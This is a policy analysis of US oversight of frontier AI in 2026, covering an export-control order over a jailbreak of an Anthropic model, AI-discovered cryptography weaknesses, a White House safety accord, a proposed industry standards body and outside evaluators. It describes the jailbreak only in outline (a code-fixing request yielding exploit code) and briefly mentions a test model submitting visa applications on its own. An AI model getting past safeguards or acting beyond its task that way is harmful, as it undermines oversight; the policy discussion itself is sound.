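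Anthropic acknowledged that the finding existed but disputed nearly everything else about it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said that thousands of hours of testing before release, some of it with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had found no "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It also argued that if officials recalled every developer's models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would halt.

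Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It said that many less capable models could find the same flaws, including GPT-5.5, which it had cited as an example on June 12, and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and Anthropic said that all eight of the other models it tried could do the same.

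This was the right comparison, especially with a Chinese model among the eight. But Anthropic ran the tests on its own behalf and didn't state in its post how many attempts or what instructions each model was given, either of which can change the result. An official would have wanted someone else to repeat the comparison, which would probably have taken days rather than months.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later gave a different account. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, he said that Anthropic refused to pull back a model after the government learned of the jailbreak, and that it was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic's two posts don't mention a request to pull back the model. If Michael is right, the company could have acted first, and its refusal may have mattered as much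 as the severity of the jailbreak.

Michael was not neutral either. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Rasser notes that Michael had also publicly called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a liar. Some people saw the June order as retaliation. Rasser doesn't rely on that theory, and argues that even a sound technical case needed a structured process.

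### What ended the order

Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled the matter by negotiation. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. According to Anti-Abuse, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks reviewing the models with Anthropic, and about 100 US companies and agencies regained Mythos 5 on June 26. In a June 30 letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required".

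The detailed technical review therefore came after the shutdown. Anthropic reported that testers at the Commerce Department's centre, then called CAISI, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If they did, their view of the old safeguards weakens the case for the order. But CAISI has not published its own account, so the public has only Anthropic's summary.

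Anthropic also promised to give designated officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign engineers to work beside government testers, share new safeguards for independent testing, and provide computing power for government research. These commitments are useful, but they also give Anthropic's staff a regular place in the testing of Anthropic's products. The company could not easily refuse them while it was negotiating to get its best models back on sale, and officials were poorly placed to question whether its engineers should take part in the testing.

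The company also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This is industry helping to write the criteria. The first version scores four things:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- breadth: how many different offensive tasks it unlocks
- ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort an attack then needs
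- discoverability: how easily someone could obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on capability gain and breadth. It might score high on discoverability, since a user could find it by chance when asking the model to fix some code. The published outline doesn't include a method for combining the four scores, so two assessors acting in good faith could still disagree about whether to withdraw the model. The choice of weights will therefore decide many later cases. Developers benefit from a heavy weight on capability gain, because they can then defend a model by pointing to a rival's model with similar capabilities. That weighting may still be correct, but officials should be the ones to set it.

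### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still switched off, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to vetted partners first, a milder restriction that delayed the public release by about two weeks. The government has not published an evaluation of the model, so outsiders can't tell what ability worried officials or whether the delay gave the partners enough time to address it.

A request is less burdensome than a worldwide licence requirement, and this one harmed OpenAI far less than the order harmed Anthropic. A request is also harder to challenge because there is no order to sue over, as Legion LegalTech did with the June order. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows.

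### Rasser's proposal

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of advanced AI models, and to give it new legal authority for emergency remedies proportionate to the problem. The agency would need proper funding, safeguards against regulatory capture, and a way for allied governments to accept one another's reviews.

The events of June suggest possible measures short of a shutdown. Anthropic blocked one behaviour and sent the affected requests to a weaker model. The government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 and had OpenAI delay a general release. All three measures were available on June 12, but no procedure required officials to consider them before restricting every foreign user.

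Developers would face the same review whether or not they were on good terms with the administration. Under Rasser's approach, a developer would have to prove its claims about fixes to the agency rather than have them presumed correct. A company that reports a flaw in another company's model would also have to prove its claim. Rasser objects that in June the government took one technology company's word over another's, and he calls it capture when unvalidated corporate claims decide public outcomes.

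One objection is that industry would capture the new agency, or a president would politicise it. Rasser answers that the present system is already open to both. This is true, but it doesn't show that an agency would do better, since lobbyists would have a permanent body to target. Much depends on details such as who appoints the agency's head and whether it must publish its reasons. The recent turnover of leaders at the Commerce Department's centre is a reason for concern.

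### The cryptography findings

In the second case, the companies brought the problem to the government themselves. In a joint statement of December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

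VandeHei reports that the private conversations began in the summer and that Google also took part, to a lesser extent. In this account the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. The public learned of it in an untidy few days:

| Date (2026) | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes separate research on post-quantum encryption, which outside cryptographers judge to be no practical threat |
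| December 2 | The NSA urges an immediate move to post-quantum encryption on national security systems, citing disclosures by AI companies; eight technology companies urge every organisation to move as soon as possible |
| December 3 | The New York Times reports that the NSA had asked for a pause in research |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI issue their joint statement |

The NSA contributed to two statements on December 2 that were hard to reconcile. Its advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), described a "significant threat" from the discoveries together with quantum computing. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other offices also said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, since a weakness may take years to exploit and replacing encryption also takes years. But *The world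 is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government have said which standards are affected, or whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

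The companies were therefore the first to judge both capability and security relevance. They had reasons to lean either way, since a dramatic finding advertises a powerful model and a reassuring one makes the government less likely to restrict the research. On the whole they seem to have acted well, since they reported a problem they could have kept quiet. They say they reported it "promptly", but nobody outside can check this because they are withholding the exact dates of discovery.

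British officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and no immediate threat. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than a second independent assessment would be, because the public doesn't know how much either government relied on the companies' own analysis.

Early knowledge was also worth money. Caputo and colleagues report that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared as investors tried to interpret the warnings. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that he couldn't give all the details. There are good reasons to warn a company that protects a large share of web traffic first, but people in such a briefing have a conflict of interest if they could profit from what they hear, even if none of them does.

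### The reported request for a pause

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to people familiar with the matter cited by the New York Times (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei adds that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that it is unclear whether every company complied. On December 8, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency had since denied holding the technology back.

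In their joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models, and were adding safeguards to keep the models from helping people develop new attacks. They announced no pause and defended continued testing, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time and pointing out that other countries also have laboratories. They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, who had written the day before that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

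*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about disclosing weaknesses from slowing their discovery. Goldwasser supports withholding details while officials assess a weakness and engineers repair it, but she doubts that anyone can contain mathematics within one country or a handful of companies. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and Fortune discloses this above the article. Readers can judge her argument without secret information, so it doesn't depend on trusting her.

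Her argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out timing. Even if rivals eventually make the same discovery, a pause could be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to finish replacing their systems first. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will surely take longer. Whether a pause would be long enough depends on how close foreign laboratories are to making the discovery, which intelligence agencies may know but the companies can only guess.

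Goldwasser also attributes the strength of modern cryptography to open inquiry and independent peer review, and she wants the research community to work with the companies and agencies. This part of her argument is less convenient for Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her when arguing against slowing research but keep their methods secret. Secrecy is probably right for now, but a few academic cryptographers with security clearances and no model to sell could review the findings without publishing them.

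The NSA is unusually well placed to check what the companies tell it. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models and handle an encryption crisis. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so its code-breakers might be able to use a weakness that alarms its defenders. Keeping the research near the agency would suit both groups. The NSA's public call for faster replacement suggests that it put defence first in this case.

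### The threat of export controls

Michael made his remarks about Anthropic in an October interview with The Information. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were and mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department as another tool. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* calls this a vow. As a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, Michael is also responsible for relations with the developers whose products he has threatened to restrict, and for how they report incidents.

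The threat of a shutdown can make companies more or less candid, depending on what triggers it. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale, and a shutdown would cost it $100 million. It estimates a 20 percent chance of a shutdown if it reports the flaw, and a 10 percent chance that officials will find the flaw and shut the model down if it doesn't. Reporting then has an expected cost of $20 million, compared with $10 million for staying silent, so the developer has a financial reason not to report.

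Officials could reverse this by testing models themselves, so that the chance of discovery rises above 20 percent, or by fining companies heavily for concealment. They could also promise that developers who report a flaw quickly won't lose their model while they fix it, unless the danger is extreme. A general threat against companies that "don't cooperate" does none of these things, because a developer can't tell whether it would be punished for hiding a flaw, having one, or disagreeing with an official about how serious it is.

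The June order probably made that last worry worse. Anthropic had warned when it released Fable 5 that people would find jailbreaks, and it had to withdraw the model over one it considered minor. Another developer might conclude that agreeing with the government's assessment is safer than contesting it. Officials would then hear their own opinion repeated by a company that has better information. Outsiders such as Amazon may also hesitate to report a flaw in a partner's model if the report could lead to a worldwide shutdown, while a rival might be too eager to report one.

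The developers have continued to speak openly despite the threat. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses after seeing what happened in June, and in December they argued publicly against slowing the research. But they are two of the largest AI companies, and their findings didn't concern a product on sale. A smaller developer with one important model has more to lose by speaking openly.

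### What a standing procedure would have changed

In June, a standing procedure would mainly have changed the order of events. Amazon would have sent its evidence to a technical office instead of having its chief executive relay it to a cabinet secretary, and would have declared its stakes in Anthropic and in its own models. Government testers would have tried the same task on other models, and Anthropic and Amazon could each have commented on the test set-up. If officials had needed to act within hours, they could have blocked the one behaviour or paused access for a few days while they checked. Anthropic would have received written reasons and known what it had to fix.

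Under the procedure, officials would still have had to decide how much risk to accept. Two reviewers could agree that the jailbreak added little to existing tools and still disagree about whether to leave the model on sale over a weekend. The procedure also would not have removed the hostility between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the Commerce Department would have kept its power to send a letter unless Congress limited it.

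Agreed rules could have set a deadline for reporting the cryptography findings, limited who received early briefings, and barred those people from trading on what they learned. Independent cryptographers could have reviewed the claim that there was no immediate threat. The government could also have published one assessment instead of several, which might have prevented some of the panic. Under such rules, a request to pause research would have stated its legal basis and an end date, and the companies could have answered it openly.

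But the companies would still have known first. No procedure starts until somebody reports a finding, and the researchers who make it have to recognise its importance and persuade their employer to tell the government. A standing role for industry could make such reports more routine, although it couldn't establish whether a foreign laboratory had already found the same weakness.

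## The White House accord and the proposed self-regulatory body

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI models. It encourages the companies to write safety standards together, and three of them were already planning an organisation to do so. Writing the standards would give the companies a larger role than they have had so far.

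### What the companies signed

The document's formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, although Microsoft has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department and Amazon supplied the finding behind the June order against Anthropic.

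Each company promises four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including hacking, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep the model from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
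3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The outside auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer that meant to block only the crudest requests for help with a cyberattack could pass if its filter blocked those reliably. The audit would be much more useful if someone other than the company specified what the controls must achieve.

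The board committee needs directors who can overrule a chief executive. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to be such a check but "dissolved on contact with" the chief executive.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that breaks a public promise to its customers can sometimes face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). But Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

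The signatories disagree about what the accord is for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility. The accord's text allows for both readings, since it says that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers this an important and widely overlooked concession, because a few weeks earlier Trump had talked of watching the industry closely through the Justice Department.

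### The Super Intelligence Force and its advisers

The White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in early October to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and shares its leadership with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and the Pentagon's Emil Michael. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology.

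*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord, while Michael is building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. But the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, so the warning rests mainly on the government's other powers. California law, by comparison, gives the largest developers 15 days to report a serious incident.

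The task force also commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it will cover threats to computer networks and vital infrastructure, biological risks and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The part on dual-use applications is closely related to military relevance.

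Several of the council's members have a large stake in the answers. Trump's first appointees, named in March 2026, included two signatories of the accord, Huang and Zuckerberg. They also included Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Larry Ellison of Oracle, which rents computing power to AI developers, and Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, co-chaired the council.

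That group had no one from OpenAI or Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Huang had said in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". Amodei, by contrast, was calling for a slowdown. Krishna and Morgan's result on opposed experts is an argument against a council that includes only one of the two.

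Recusal may not solve the problem. The conflict-of-interest law that covers the Commerce Department's testers generally covers government advisers too, but officials can waive it for an advisory committee member whose expertise they need. The law also doesn't apply to broad policy questions that affect a large and diverse group of people. A general survey of AI risk might not require anyone to step aside, but a recommendation aimed at a handful of developers probably would. Readers of the report will need to know who worked on each chapter and whether any of them had a waiver.

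### The body that three companies were planning

The plan for a standards body began with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* summarises the framework he published on July 14. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required for releasing a model in the United States. Hassabis expected most of the funding to come from industry, because the body would need expert staff and large amounts of computing power.

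Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that sets and enforces rules for its members, US brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Within days of Hassabis's proposal, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was also considering an independent regulator, with input from industry.

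By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint body. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the talks began before Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15.

The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies decided to go ahead without the government. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

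The organizers of the proposed self-regulatory body hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had considered several well-known people for chief executive. By early December they had not announced a launch, and nobody had explained what the body could do to a company that broke its rules.

Other companies were unenthusiastic. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Both men have commercial reasons to object, since Meta and Cohere compete with the three companies planning the body. Gomez's concern is still fair, because a small developer might have to follow expensive rules that its largest competitors wrote.

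### How FINRA works

FINRA's authority comes from federal law. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it, so a broker that dislikes its rules can't leave and stay in business. FINRA charges its members fees, inspects their records and tests the people who want to sell securities.

FINRA files each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Some changes, including many to fees, take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. Brokers thus help draft the rules, while a public agency decides whether they become binding.

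FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and it can bar a person from the industry. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power alone.

Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. This safeguard owes much to a scandal at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which ran the Nasdaq market and policed its dealers. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of the 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks they studied. By sticking to even eighths, dealers kept the gap between their buying and selling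 prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense, when competition might have cut it to 12.5 cents.

The SEC reported in 1996 that the association had been slow to investigate and that dealers had too much influence over it. The association agreed to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. Federal supervision had not prevented the abuse, which two outsiders uncovered by analysing prices that anyone could obtain. Outsiders would find it much harder to catch similar abuse at an AI standards body that kept its test results secret.

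### What the AI plan leaves out

| Feature | FINRA | The AI companies' plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law for nearly all brokers | Three companies planning it, with no law to make others join |
| Approval of rules | SEC, usually after public comment | No government role |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | No published composition |
| Discipline | Fines, suspensions and expulsion, with appeal to the SEC and the courts | No published powers |
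| Funding | Fees from thousands of members | Mostly industry money in Hassabis's proposal |

The most serious gap is the lack of compulsory membership. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) bases its argument for a financial-style body on competition, because a developer that spends longer on safety releases its model later and loses customers to those that don't. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $200 million in sales if its rivals release on time, but only $20 million if they all wait. The developer might accept the smaller loss but refuse the larger one. A voluntary body can't promise its members the smaller loss while a strong competitor stays outside.

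Expulsion would also be a weaker penalty in AI. A broker that FINRA expels can't deal with the public, but a developer outside the AI body could keep selling its models. The AI body would have only a few members, each paying a large share of its budget, so one member's threat to leave could be enough to soften a rule. FINRA has thousands of members, and losing one would usually matter little.

A voluntary standard could still have some effect. Large customers might refuse to buy from a developer that doesn't follow it, insurers might charge that developer more, and a court might treat the standard as evidence of what a careful company does. All of this depends on people outside the industry trusting the standard, which depends on who writes it.

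Thomas would let the industry write binding rules under government oversight. This is closer to FINRA, and to what the companies originally wanted, than the plan they settled on.

### Other designs

The July Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accepts the FINRA model as a reasonable starting point but would divide the work. One organisation would write the safety specifications, a second would build the testing tools, and others would evaluate models. AI companies could pay for the tools but could not fund decisions about what "safe" means. The article compares companies that pay their own evaluators with bond issuers that paid the agencies rating their bonds, an arrangement that damaged trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis.

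They also warn that a majority of public directors may not be enough. Directors who join as outsiders can acquire ties to the industry, so a board may come to side with the companies even if its formal rules stay the same. Fixed terms and regular disclosure of new interests would help.

In an October article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen concedes more to the companies. The six signatories would be the core members of a self-regulatory body. A second class of members, including hospitals and banks that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups, would advise on standards. If the core members rejected its advice, the second class could say so publicly or take the matter to an official chosen by the task force. Outsiders could complain, but the companies would still write the standards. The July design protects the standards better, provided someone outside the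 industry will pay for them.

Gadinis, who teaches law at Berkeley, wants an independent board modelled on the one that writes international accounting standards. Accountants' own associations founded that board's predecessor in 1973 and ran it for a quarter of a century. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the current board replaced it, with members who worked full time, left their firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but none of its other decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

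Gadinis prefers a self-regulatory body to a federal agency because of a June 2026 Supreme Court decision, which he reads as putting every agency except the Federal Reserve under the President's control. An AI regulator could then change its findings whenever the White House wanted. The same reasoning weakens the case for the FINRA model, since the SEC, which oversees FINRA, would also be under the President's control.

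The accounting history also shows a difficulty with his proposal. The accountants reformed their club because they wanted the SEC to let companies use its rules in American markets. The AI companies already have access to the market and, with the accord, the President's public approval. To get them to accept an independent board, a government would need something comparable to offer or withhold, such as federal contracts or exemption from stricter state laws.

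Standards are also harder to write for AI than for company accounts. Accountants had centuries of bookkeeping to draw on, whereas the July article describes AI testing as having no settled science, with benchmarks that models quickly master and results reported without margins of error. An independent board would have to revise its standards often and would need help from people who work with the newest models, most of whom are employed by the developers.

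### Whether the companies need an antitrust exemption

Competitors who meet to write common rules risk breaking antitrust law. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach an exemption for AI to the annual defence bill. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, favour a narrow exemption.

How much antitrust protection the companies need depends on what they agree to. Adopting a shared hacking test is routine for standards bodies in other industries, but agreeing to hold back new models for three months leaves customers with less choice and lets the companies keep prices up on existing models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents this second case to its contributors and asks whether existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a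 cartel, or whether such agreements need special protection.

Existing law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits. Under a 2004 statute, a body that notifies the antitrust agencies of its work generally faces only actual damages, rather than the usual triple damages, if it loses. The court must also weigh the benefits of what the body did. To qualify, the body must have open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A body of three developers might fail that test, and even if it passed, the statute wouldn't protect the companies that take part. The companies' worry about liability is therefore reasonable, but they could reduce the risk by opening the body to others.

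A 1988 Supreme Court case, *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, shows why the law calls for balance. A private association wrote the electrical code that most American states and cities adopted, and in 1980 its members voted on whether to allow plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipe, who said that plastic was a fire hazard, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Group leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390, and a maker of plastic pipe later won damages. The steel companies might have been right about safety, but the result of a packed vote could not show whether they were.

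*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks without one. The public evidence does not support so harsh a judgment of the companies' motives. Even so, Congress could limit the opportunity for abuse. An exemption might cover test methods and incident reports but exclude prices and customers, require an official at every meeting, and expire after a few years. Congress could also require separate government approval for any agreement to delay releases, because such an agreement benefits the companies in the same way whether or not it makes anyone safer.

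### Objections to self-regulation

Many critics want the government to write the standards. In a September 16 letter published by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for binding federal rules and mandatory independent audits. The coalition argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow, and the accord signed two weeks later has the same weakness.

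Writers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have made related arguments. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, focuses on making developers' decisions serve the public interest. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want international rules that give a voice to civil society and to people AI affects. They think only quick action by Congress can restore public trust.

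Supporters of self-regulation can reply that Congress is unlikely to act quickly, and that a voluntary standard in 2027 might do more good than a better law in 2030. Duball reports that Trump opposes new federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, with House Speaker Mike Johnson saying that an earlier set of House AI proposals was "rendered obsolete". Technical expertise is also concentrated in the companies.

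This is a good argument for letting companies draft standards, but it does little to justify leaving the government out. SEC staff don't need to know how to run a brokerage to publish a proposed rule, collect objections and reject the rule if the objections are sound. An agency could do the same with a draft AI standard, relying on critics and rival developers to find faults in it. The agency would need far fewer specialists than one that wrote everything itself.

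The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is friendlier to the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways but finds that it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. People who distrust regulators have another reason to like a voluntary arrangement, since a mistaken private standard is easier to abandon than a mistaken law. That advantage shrinks if the government later copies the standard into law, a possibility raised in the accord.

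### Judging military relevance without secrets

A self-regulatory body could measure a model's capabilities well because it would have the developers' expertise, and common tests would let officials compare models from different companies. It could also help assess foreign availability by running the same tests on Chinese models that anyone can download, though its members would all gain from a finding that their foreign rivals were less safe.

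The body would need help judging military relevance, because it would not know what a foreign military lacks. Nguyen proposes a "national security bridge", in which an institution such as Sandia National Laboratories helps decide what the body measures. For example, intelligence agencies might learn that a foreign service struggles to stay hidden inside the networks it enters. Scientists with security clearances could then write a test of whether a model can help with that, and the body could run the test without learning the reason for it.

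Some secret information would still leak, because someone who saw several new tests on the same narrow skill could guess what worried the agencies, and the body's members would include companies with staff and customers around the world. The government would do better to keep its most revealing tests to itself, as it does with the NSA's classified benchmark, and let the industry body handle the rest.

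The body's test results can also become national security secrets. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, FINRA's inspections have never produced information that was a national security asset, but a body testing every leading model before release soon would, and foreign spies would have good reason to target it. If a tester at the industry body had found the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI did, for example, the body would have needed rules on whom to tell first and whether member companies could see a dangerous result from a competitor's model.

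Too much secrecy would create a different problem, also raised in the article, because the body could become an arm of the intelligence agencies without the legal checks that apply to them. Clayton has experience with both industry self-regulation and intelligence, having supervised FINRA as chairman of the SEC before leading the intelligence community. His task force could settle much of the secrecy question by letting the industry body publish its methods for testing hacking ability, while officials with access to intelligence decide which scores justify a control.

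## Outside evaluators in place of developers

The White House accord calls for outside audits of each signatory's controls, and it apparently lets each company choose its own auditor. Several organisations already do such work on AI models as third-party evaluators, which are neither the model's maker nor the government. They could give officials expertise close to the developers' own without having any developer judge its own model. How much this helps depends on how much the evaluators rely on developers for money, staff and access.

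### Who tests the models, and who pays

The best-known evaluator is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies what AI models can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. METR relies mainly on donations. It lists foundations, wealthy individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and bars donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be a large expense.

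METR's access grew quickly during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models for a pilot study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For a September review of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had the model for ten business days and also received its scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one staff interview (METR, 2026). Anthropic could then edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" to the company (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

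Anthropic also named as evaluators SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. Accenture is an awkward choice because it earns more when Anthropic's products do well. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude.

Evaluators also differ on which donations they accept. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits, had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Some of it came from employees of leading AI companies, whose money METR would refuse. Brundage presents these donors as insiders who want more accountability. They may well be, but they may also own shares in the companies under audit.

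An evaluator's ownership can change after officials come to rely on it. In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a private company, to test models on its behalf, as Scale announced in *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*. Scale argued that its tests would spare governments the cost of building their own. Four months later Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale.

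### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's longest assessment so far, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows what an outsider with good access can find. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at the company between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

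METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and saying that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but nobody outside could have known how close the estimate was to two.

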